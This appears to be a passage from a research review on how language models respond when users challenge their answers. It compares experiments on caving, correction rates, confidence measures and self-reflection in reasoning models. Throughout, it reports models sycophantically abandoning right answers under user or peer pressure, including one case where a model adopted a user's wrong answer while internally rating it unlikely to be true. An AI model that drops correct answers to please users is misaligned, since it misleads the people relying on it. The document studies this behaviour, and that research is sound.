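A model that could tell its errors from its right answers would give up the errors more readily when a user objects. Gemma 3 27B did something like this when checking its own answers, endorsing 68% of its wrong trivia answers and 98% of its right ones. Most experiments that challenge a model's answers show a similar pattern, but in one, the challenges overturned many right answers and corrected few wrong ones. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts, because a model can abandon a wrong answer without finding the right one.

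### How often challenged models change their answers

The FlipFlop experiment of 2023, the source of several of the empty challenges described earlier, was an early large comparison. Laban and colleagues ran 67,640 conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks, leaving out any task on which a model did little better than chance. All ten models changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones, by 3 to 25 percentage points. These are five of them:

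| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 |
| Claude 2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.8% | 63.5% | −16.8 |

Models changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones, which Laban and colleagues take as a sign that models are less certain when they are wrong, but they did not measure confidence. The wording of the challenge mattered more than whether the answer was right. When asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?", the models changed 21% of their right answers and 31% of their wrong ones. When told "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 54% of their right answers and 69% of their wrong ones.

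Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025), in *TRUTH DECAY*, pressured models for up to seven turns. Their simulated user criticised the answer, asked whether the model was sure, cited other people's opinions or stated an answer as fact. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the rate at which Claude Haiku changed its answer rose to 50% by the fourth turn when its first answer was wrong, but stayed at about 10% when its first answer was right.

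These rates apply to each follow-up, so the models lost more right answers over a whole conversation than the 10% suggests. A model that changed 10% of its remaining right answers at each of seven turns would end with 48% of the original ones. In one of the settings, Claude's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.2% by the seventh follow-up. The 50% counts any change, and eight of the nine alternatives to a wrong option are also wrong, so it shows that Claude Haiku dropped wrong answers more readily than right ones but doesn't show that it corrected them. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are not confident in their errors, but they too inferred this from how often answers changed.

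### Reply length and the correction rate

A model that has to answer a challenge in a few words has little chance to work out what went wrong. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how much this matters. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote freely up to a fixed number of tokens. The software then added "Final answer" and an opening bracket, and took the most probable option letter as the model's answer. The Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off.

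| Model and test | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
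| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Longer replies raised the correction rate in every pair and had much less effect on the cave rate. The accuracy gains for the Qwen3 models at 1,024 tokens and the loss for Qwen3-8B at 96 tokens are statistically clear. The other changes could be due to chance.

The correction rate is a lower limit on the share of wrong answers a model abandoned, because it doesn't count switches from one wrong option to another. With 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned at least 43% of its wrong answers, compared with 14% of its right ones. This is the clearest evidence among the challenge experiments that a model can hold its true answers more firmly than its false ones.

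Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 6% of Qwen3-4B's replies were cut off. The model abandoned 38.7% of its right answers when its reply was cut off and 12.4% when it could finish. Hard questions probably produce the longest replies, so this comparison exaggerates the harm from cutting a reply short. The comparisons in the table avoid this problem because each pair uses the same questions.

The opening of a reply can be misleading. OLMo-2 began 80% of its full replies to the MMLU challenges with concessions such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. When the software made it answer immediately, without any other text, it never changed an answer.

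### The break-even rule

Whether a challenge raises accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong first answers. Zhang's equation for self-checks applies here too. With an accuracy of $a$ before the challenge, a correction rate of $c$ and a cave rate of $k$, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

Lee solves this for the accuracy of the first answers. The change is positive when $c - ac > ak$, or $c > a(c+k)$, which gives

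$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with 1,024 tokens, the break-even accuracy is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136) = 76%. The model's first answers were 66.0% right, which is below that, so the challenge should help. The equation gives a gain of 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = +5.7 points. With 96 tokens, the break-even accuracy drops to 59%. The model's initial accuracy of 65.8% is above break-even, and the equation gives a change of −1.3 points. Both results match Lee's measurements.

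The agreement was guaranteed, because the rule follows from the definitions of the two rates. The rule predicts the effect on new questions only if the rates stay the same, and they may not. For example, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers on MMLU but 3.6% on ARC.

The rule explains why accuracy fell in the FlipFlop experiment even though every model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. Even if GPT-4 had corrected every wrong answer it changed, its break-even accuracy would have been about 30.3 / (30.3 + 10.4) = 74%. It started at 88%, so it had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

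### Whether one tendency governs both kinds of change

A model might be more or less likely to change its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Lee tested this with a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the network's internal activity. He trained the probe only on questions the model had got wrong, to separate the answers the model kept from those it corrected. He then applied the probe to questions the model had got right, to see whether it could separate kept answers from abandoned ones.

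When replies were short, the probe could partly predict whether the model would change its answer, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69 across the layers of three models. With 1,024-token replies, the AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.60, and the probe added nothing to what token-level confidence already predicted. The probe used activity recorded after the challenge but before the reply, which is the same for long and short replies, so the difference must come from what the model wrote. When the model could work through the question, its initial readiness to change no longer predicted whether it would.

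Lee also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern of activity to one layer of the network. He took the pattern from the difference between right answers that the model kept and right answers that it abandoned, hoping to make the model keep more of its right answers. In Qwen3-4B, strong steering made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero and the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, while accuracy stayed the same.

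Steering only the answers likely to be right would avoid this, if the software could identify them. Steering would have added 6.9 points to Qwen3-4B's accuracy with perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, but it added at most 0.4 with the best predictions available (an AUROC of 0.81 for correctness). Lee tested steering on the Qwen3 models without having them generate a reply. Caving and correcting are most closely linked in that condition, so steering might work more selectively with full replies.

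### An experiment with few corrections

Tran found nearly the reverse of Lee's result. He put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which first got 119 right and 81 wrong. He then repeated the same conversations with different second messages:

| User's second message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 12 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
| Agreement | 8 (7%) | 2 (2%) |
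| Objection without an alternative | 71 (60%) | 12 (15%) |
| A plausible wrong answer | 77 (65%) | 1 (1%) |
| The right answer | 10 (8%) | 57 (70%) |

Objecting to the model's answer without offering another cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. Tran concludes that whether the model corrects itself depends on the answer given in the user's message, not on the objection. Across the models and question sets he kept in the analysis, stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model.

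The question format probably explains much of the disagreement with Lee. Errors are easier to correct when the options are listed, as in Gemma's self-checks. With four options, a random switch corrects an error a third of the time, whereas without options a model cannot work out a name it has never learned. The studies also differ in how much room the model has to reason. Tran's standard messages ask for brief answers, and he cautions that he did not test step-by-step reconsideration. His correction rate of 15% is close to Qwen3-4B's 12.3% with 96 tokens. An experiment that varied both question format and reply length, with the same model and questions, would show how much each contributes.

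Qwen2.5-7B lost 60% of its right answers, and Qwen3-4B lost at most 14%. Neither explanation accounts for this difference, because changing a right answer produces an error in either format, and longer replies did not make Lee's models give in less. The model itself may be the reason, since Qwen2.5-7B also gave in very easily to simulated peers in an experiment described below.

Tran's counts show that errors went uncorrected, but not that they were held firmly. When Tran let Qwen2.5-7B reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of the 81 questions it had twice got wrong and 62% of those it had twice got right. It therefore gave up its repeated errors more often than its repeated right answers.

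Two of Tran's other tests are weaker evidence of firmness than they may appear. In one, Tran told the model to keep its answer unless it was sure the answer was wrong. All 81 errors remained after one request, and repeating it through the tenth turn corrected only three. That wording favours the old answer, and so may the choice-supportive bias seen in other models. In the other test, asking the question in a fresh chat corrected none of the errors. But Tran used greedy decoding, so a fresh chat should nearly always reproduce the first answer, however weakly the model favoured it.

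Tran tested three more models in two preregistered replications, fixing the measures and decision rule in advance. By the main scoring method, messages without an answer string corrected at most 10% of the remaining errors in the new samples. He also inserted a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the right answer and 2% to 12% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also led the models to abandon 22% to 70% of the answers they had twice got right.

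### How confidence moves during a conversation

Tran recorded four confidence measures on the same conversations: stated confidence, length-corrected token-level confidence, P(True), and a probe trained on first answers to predict whether they were right. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones before and after the user objected and proposed a wrong answer. The last column shows how this changed when the user only asked again.

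| Measure (Qwen2.5-7B) | AUROC, first answers | AUROC after a misleading objection | Mean change when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | −0.10 |
| Token-level confidence | 0.852 | 0.630 | +0.14 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | +0.01 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | +0.15 |

When a user asked again without giving new information, stated confidence fell and token-level confidence rose. Tran attributes the rise to fluency, because a model assigns higher probability to words it is repeating. High token-level confidence in a repeated error is therefore poor evidence that the model has checked it. The fall in stated confidence occurred mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence was already too low, averaging 0.28 against an accuracy of 0.59.

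The probe's score rose by 0.38 on errors that survived the first repeat, or by 0.32 on questions left out of the probe's training. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer after the user supplied it. So in Qwen2.5-7B, the score tracked the answer the model settled on, whether or not it was true. The same result also appeared in Llama-3-8B, but not on new questions in four other models.

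P(True) for the current answer, by contrast, fell by 0.85 on average when Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to a misleading user's wrong one. The model had apparently adopted the user's answer while assigning it a low probability of being true.

Tran tracks how confidence changes but does not test whether confidence in the first answer predicted which errors would survive. When asked to keep any answer it was not sure was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its errors, so that condition cannot be used to compare corrected errors with surviving ones.

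### Unanimous peers

The best evidence for the view that models hold false answers more firmly than true ones comes from a conformity experiment. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six invented peers. When three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their errors. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong one, and corrected 51.5% of their errors when all six agreed on the right one.

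Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it, because the rate at which models abandoned right answers rose by 47 points, while the rate at which they corrected errors rose by 19. But half the peers in the baseline already backed the right answer, which left less room for the correction rate to rise. For example, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when its peers were all wrong and corrected 98.2% of its errors when they were all right, so it was about equally easy to move either way. Its results still fit the paper's claim because its baseline rates were 4.1% and 55.6%, so the first rose by about 91 points and the second by about 43.

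The other three models did abandon right answers under unanimous wrong peers more often than they corrected errors under unanimous right ones:

| Model | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Errors corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Gemma-2-9B's 5% may not mean that it held firmly to its wrong answers. It changed 30.6% of all its answers when every peer was right, so most of its changes must have ended in a wrong answer that no peer had suggested. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder. They collected a confidence rating from 1 to 10 with each first answer, but did not compare right and wrong answers that had the same rating.

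### Whether confidence explains the difference

A model may abandon its errors more often simply because it is less confident in them. Suppose that 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones are confident, and that it keeps 95% of confident answers and 50% of the others, whether they are right or wrong. It then keeps

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 86\%$$

of its right answers and

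$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.50 = 68\%$$

of its wrong ones. The gap of 18 points looks like sensitivity to truth, but this model has none beyond what its confidence already contained. Once it has committed itself to a confident error, it defends that error exactly as it defends a confident right answer.

There is good reason to think that a model's confidence in an answer affects whether it keeps that answer. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) define a margin $S_0 = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$, where $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the probabilities the model gives to the true answer and to a false one. Social pressure lowers the margin, and the model switches to the false answer if the reduction is larger than $S_0$. A reduction of 1.5 would change the answer if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 (a margin of 0.4), but not if they were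 0.9 and 0.1 (a margin of 2.2).

Across 56 open models, messages that endorsed a false answer overturned between 17% and 55% of right answers, depending on the wording, while messages that endorsed nothing overturned less than 1%. De Marez and colleagues tested only questions on which the model preferred the true answer, as Nikeghbal and colleagues did with their written arguments. In De Marez and colleagues' model, though, sensitivity to truth would require a larger push against a wrong answer than against a right answer with the same margin.

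In Lee's data, token-level confidence in a right first answer predicted whether the model would abandon it, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. Adding a probe of the network's activity before the challenge raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs. But with full replies, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Lee does not report an AUROC for wrong answers.

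Differences in confidence alone could produce Qwen3-4B's gap. Suppose the model abandoned 11.3% of all answers with at least 90% confidence and 80% of all others, whether or not they were right. If 97% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones were in the confident group, it would abandon about 13% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones, close to the rates Lee measured. These assumptions are invented, though not unreasonable, so Lee's published rates do not show that the model treated equally confident right and wrong answers differently.

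Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, used sampling agreement instead. They asked a model each question up to 100 times, then had a user suggest a new option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to it, averaged over all seven.

| Questions | All samples agreed | Samples differed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
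| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The averages combine very different results. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its samples agreed and 77% when they differed. On medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 switched 17% of the time when its samples agreed and 18% when they differed. Guo and colleagues chose not to separate right first answers from wrong ones, because that information is not available to a model. The result may therefore arise partly because right answers are more stable, as in the pooled studies discussed earlier.

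Questions without a right answer avoid that problem. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for verdicts on 240 short moral stories and compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's objection. Across ten of these models, a fairly confident opposing opinion changed about 40 percentage points more verdicts when the model's 21 repeated answers had been clearly divided than when they had all agreed. A model therefore holds an answer more firmly when its samples agree, even when there is no truth for it to detect. Unanimous verdicts still changed sometimes, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 17% more of them with the objection than without it.

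A fair test would challenge right and wrong answers at the same level of confidence. The challenge experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Answers challenged | Confidence measured | Right and wrong compared at equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Right and wrong | None | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Right and wrong | None | No |
| Lee | Right and wrong | Token-level | No |
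| Tran | Right and wrong | Four measures | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Right and wrong | Stated | No |
| De Marez and colleagues | Right only | Token-level | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Right and wrong, pooled | Sampling agreement | No |
| Huang and Zhang | Right and wrong | Sampling agreement | Approximately |

(Researchers have also compared how sensitive confident errors and confident right answers are to small perturbations, but a perturbation is not a challenge.)

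### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Huang and Zhang came closest to a fair test, using arithmetic problems. In each problem, the model reads a description of a short program that repeatedly changes two counters, then answers whether one counter ends up larger or smaller than a given number. The problems are hard enough that a model given the same one repeatedly will give both answers. Huang and Zhang could therefore replay one conversation in which the model had answered a question correctly and another in which it had answered the same question wrongly, and challenge the answer in both. Because the question is the same, its difficulty can't explain a difference in how firmly the model holds the two answers.

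Sampling agreement still has to be accounted for. If a model answers "smaller" in 12 of 16 attempts, challenging one of its four "larger" answers will often make it switch to "smaller", whichever is true. Huang and Zhang account for this by averaging results from questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. Let $t$ be the extra rate at which the model gives up an answer because it is wrong, and $m$ the extra rate because it is the model's less common answer. When the model is usually right, its wrong answers are the less common ones, so the rate at which it gives up wrong answers exceeds the rate for right answers by $t + m$. When it is usually wrong, the difference is $t - m$. The average of the two differences is $t$.

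When challenged with a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, even when the wrong answer was the one it usually gave. The difference was 60.7 points on questions it usually got right and 41.4 points on questions it usually got wrong, for an average of 51 points. The table shows this average for the five models that had enough questions of both kinds. All rates are net of changes that happened without a challenge.

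| Model | User asserts the opposite answer | User says only that the answer seems wrong | Questions usually right / usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +51 | +65 | 14 / 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +35 | +6 | 4 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +26 | +29 | 3 / 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +22 | +31 | 12 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −17 | +4 | 27 / 8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception. Whether it held false answers more firmly than true ones depended on what the user said. When the user asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, on both kinds of question. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, the difference could be due to chance. After "Are you sure?", it abandoned wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points.

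The method assumes that being the less usual answer has the same effect on both kinds of question, and it balances sampling agreement only on average. Huang and Zhang did not record stated or token-level confidence, and for three of the five models one or both groups contain fewer than five questions. Still, confidence as measured by sampling agreement does not easily explain Sonnet 4.6's difference of more than 40 points in both groups.

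The models' written replies suggest that the difference comes from whether a model works through the numbers when challenged. Without a challenge, Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six civil challenges, the share rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 85% of the replies with working ended on the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any working. In one conversation, it correctly answered "smaller" despite miscalculating the counter as 93 instead of 87. When challenged, it announced a careful recalculation but showed no working, and gave a new value of 94, just above the threshold of 93.5.

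Written working can also make a model less likely to correct an error. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answers with prepared ones, some with a complete correct derivation and some with a derivation that went wrong at one step and carried the mistake through to the end. After a mild objection, the model abandoned 6% of the correct answers and corrected 57% of the wrong ones. After "Are you sure?" it abandoned 4% and corrected 38%. It therefore still revised wrong answers much more often than correct ones, even though both came with derivations. But its correction rates were 29 and 41 percentage points lower than when the wrong answer was given without working.

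Sonnet 4.6 named the faulty step or gave its true value in 39% of its sampled replies to the flawed derivations, and all of that 39% ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 did not identify the fault in any of its sampled replies.

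## What reasoning models do after their first answer

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely worked through the numbers until someone challenged it. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer without being asked, in their written working (the trace). *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this checking turns a wrong answer into a right one.

### Candidate answers within a trace

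Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Math500 was the easiest set, and the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American competition, were the hardest. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read every trace and recorded each line that answered the problem or left only a trivial step, such as taking the last three digits of a number. Each recorded line is a candidate answer, and a reflection is the text between one candidate and the next. Human annotators checked 426 candidates and accepted 94% of them.

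A reflection is confirmatory if the model keeps its answer, right or wrong. It is corrective if the model changes a wrong answer to a right one. The model can also replace one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and usually under 2% were corrective.

That 2% is the share of reflections that are corrective, not the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with five candidates each, so there are four reflections per trace and 400 in total. Its first candidate is right in 80 traces, and it keeps those answers. It corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones, a correction rate of 30%, but only 6 of the 400 reflections, or 1.5%, are corrective. The share of corrective reflections is low because most first answers are right, and because a model can confirm an answer many times but usually corrects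 it only once.

### How many wrong first answers the models corrected

The accuracy of first candidates and final answers puts a lower limit on the correction rate. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the accuracy of the first candidates and of the final answers. With $c$ and $k$ again the correction and cave rates, Zhang's equation gives

$$\frac{a' - a}{1 - a} = c - \frac{k\,a}{1-a}.$$

The left side is the net share of errors corrected. It equals the correction rate if the model never abandons a right answer, and is lower otherwise. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the accuracies Kang and colleagues report.

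| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share corrected, all sets | Math500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 2% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
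| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 4% |

The models therefore corrected at least 7% to 19% of their wrong first answers, depending on the model. These rates are several times the share of reflections that were corrective. The true rates could be much higher for the most accurate models. If DeepSeek-R1-0528 changed 1% of its right first answers to wrong ones, its correction rate would be about 22% instead of 14%.

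The Math500 column needs more caution because mistakes by the extractor could inflate it. If the extractor misread a first candidate, that candidate would look like an error, and the right final answer would look like a correction. Annotators rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, and only 5% to 16% of first candidates on Math500 were counted as wrong, so misreadings could account for many of the apparent errors.

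Kang and colleagues recommend stopping many traces early to save computation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it wrote 30% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They consider the drop modest, but the model made about a quarter more errors.

They also conclude that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, which would be odd if low confidence prompted the reflection. The conclusion depends on how one measures reflection. Six of the eight models produced more candidate answers on Math500 than on the harder AIME 2024, but all eight wrote more tokens after their first candidate on AIME 2024.

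Training on examples of self-correction did not make models better at it. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on traces for the same 6,000 problems, varying the share of traces that contained a correction from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as the share increased. At 5% per candidate, four further candidates would correct 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of errors, if the chances were independent. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's first-candidate accuracy by 7.7 points and its gain from reflection by 0.1 points.

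### Checking an answer and diagnosing an error

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces into seventeen types. Most of the reflective steps were self-monitoring, in which the model checks its work for mistakes. The model rarely worked out what had caused a mistake or changed its strategy as a result, which may help explain why so much checking leaves errors in place.

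Chen and colleagues then looked at the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model, made after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five changes concerned formatting. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

These results look worse than the 14% net correction rate for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but that figure is for a later version of the model. The two teams may also place the first answer at different points in the reasoning. Kang and colleagues count any tentative answer there, and a model may revise a tentative answer more readily than one it has settled on.

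In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the trace after that answer and gave the model instructions and examples for a fuller kind of reflection, in which it finds the cause of the failure, considers what would have happened under a different choice, and adjusts its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 errors (69%).

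This is good evidence that the models could correct many of the errors. It is weaker evidence that the kind of reflection made the difference, because Chen and colleagues report no comparison in which the models simply tried again from the same point. They also chose only wrong answers, and asking a model to find the cause of a failure implies that its answer was wrong.

These results don't show how many right answers the same instructions would overturn. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.3% of its MATH problems right. If the instructions corrected 69% of the remaining errors, they would add about 2.6 percentage points, but overturning 2.7% of the right answers would cancel that gain. On the older AIME problems, where it got 87% right, the instructions would have to overturn about 10% of the right answers to cancel the gain from the same correction rate.

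In the traces of MiniMax-M2, a newer model, self-monitoring was more common when the answer was right than when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 did not show this difference. MiniMax-M2's traces still seldom included a search for the causes of its mistakes.

### Repeating the same kind of error

On an open-ended task, a model can abandon a wrong answer and then make the same mistake in its next one. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

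Three language models graded each question, which had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one and could not copy a known test question. The models being tested were told which of their questions had failed, explained the failures and tried again. This reflection was therefore prompted and began with outside information about which answers were wrong.

The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44% after the second attempt, so the models replaced about 27% of their failed questions with acceptable ones. Among the second attempts that failed, 85.4% had the same type of fault as the first. A few types of fault were so common that 74.7% would have matched by chance, so only the difference of about 11 points is evidence that the models tend to repeat a fault.

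In one example, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads, reasoning that it was widely known but not part of the test, although the test does include it. After the riddle failed, the model submitted it again with the same justification. It identified the relevant rule both times but misapplied it.

Reasoning models had no advantage over other models. Weatherhead and colleagues report a smaller average gain for reasoning models (0.036, against 0.111 for the others), but their results for individual models average about 0.22 for both groups. Asking only for replacement questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written self-critique. These results suggest that much of the improvement came from trying again.

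### Early mistakes and late checks

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, give a mathematical account of when another try after reflection is better than a fresh start. In their model, a solution is a series of steps, and the language model gives each possible next step a score. Whenever reflection marks a step as wrong, its score falls by a fixed amount $\eta$. After $n$ such marks, the score is

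$$\ell = \ell_0 - \eta\,n,$$

where $\ell_0$ is the original score. If reflection judges steps correctly with probability $p$, the best value is $\eta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

For $p = 0.8$, this is $\log 4$, so each mark divides the odds of choosing the step by four. Suppose a model starts with a 90% chance of taking a wrong first step and a 10% chance of taking the right one. The odds in favour of the wrong step are 9 to 1. One mark reduces them to 2.25 to 1, which gives the right step a 31% chance. A second reduces them to 0.56 to 1, which raises that chance to 64%.

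However, this works only if reflection finds the step where the solution first went wrong. Suppose the mistake is in the first step of a 20-step solution, but the model always looks for faults in the second half. It can rule out one ending after another while keeping the same wrong first step. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of a correct first step would not rise in the first thousand attempts.

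The model's initial confidence in a wrong step still matters, because the more probable the step was, the more signs of error it takes for the model to abandon it. But the model can correct an early mistake it was confident in, if it finds the mistake during reflection, sooner than one it was less sure of but never re-examines.

Wolf and colleagues compared this account with traces from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 problems. They cut each trace about every 1,000 tokens, had the model continue from there, and measured how often it reached the right answer. In successful traces, this rate generally rose towards 1, with occasional reversals. In failed traces, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most self-corrections in the successful traces changed the rate only slightly, some reduced it, and a few raised it sharply. Wolf and colleagues also found that models often return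 to a line of reasoning they have already rejected, and that these loops account for many of the failures.

### Whether confidence rises on wrong paths too

A low chance of reaching the right answer need not make a model less confident in the answer it is heading for. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracks token-level confidence in Qwen3-VL-8B as it works step by step through mathematics questions about images. At each point $t$ in the trace, the measure is

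$$\Delta(t) = P(\hat a \mid x, r_{\le t}) - P(\hat a \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $r_{\le t}$ is the working so far, and $\hat a$ is the answer that the model eventually gives. If that answer has a probability of 0.30 before any working and 0.85 halfway through, the increase is 0.55. On average, confidence grew at a similar rate whether the answer turned out to be right or wrong.

Part of this growth is a selection effect, because the study tracks $\hat a$, the answer the model ends up choosing, and its probability will tend to be high by the end of the trace whether it is right or wrong. The measure also subtracts the starting value, so right answers could have had higher confidence throughout without the measure showing it. The result therefore shows that a rise in confidence is not a sign that an answer is right, but the level of confidence may still be informative.

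*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looks only at multiple-choice questions about images that a model got wrong. Before writing any working, the model gave the right option an average probability of 0.285, slightly above the 0.268 it gave the wrong option it later chose. A quarter of the way through the working, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead until the end. In these cases, the working created the error. But the sample contains only final errors, so it leaves out every question on which the model dropped a wrong option before answering.

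There is some evidence that confidence can distinguish right traces from wrong ones. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on the whole sequence of token-level confidences in a trace. The sequence contains information about the final answer's correctness that simple summaries miss. Most of this information comes near the end of the trace, when the model has little reasoning left in which to change its answer.

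Expressions of doubt also predict errors better than they predict corrections. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for a set of observations, eight models expressed more uncertainty and backtracked more around the middle of traces that ended in a wrong answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) studied more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models during training. The models changed their approach partway through in only about 6.3% of traces, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. Hard problems may cause both the change of approach and the error, so this does not show that changing approach causes errors.

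d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If uncertainty helped a model to revise the right answers, changes of approach should have been more useful when entropy was high. They did not become reliably helpful. Gemma's stated confidence likewise did not predict which of its revisions would succeed.

A model can also lose a right answer by reasoning further. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a right answer early and ended with a wrong one in 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. The total includes traces in which the model never had the right answer early on, so 3.4% is not the share of early right answers that it lost.

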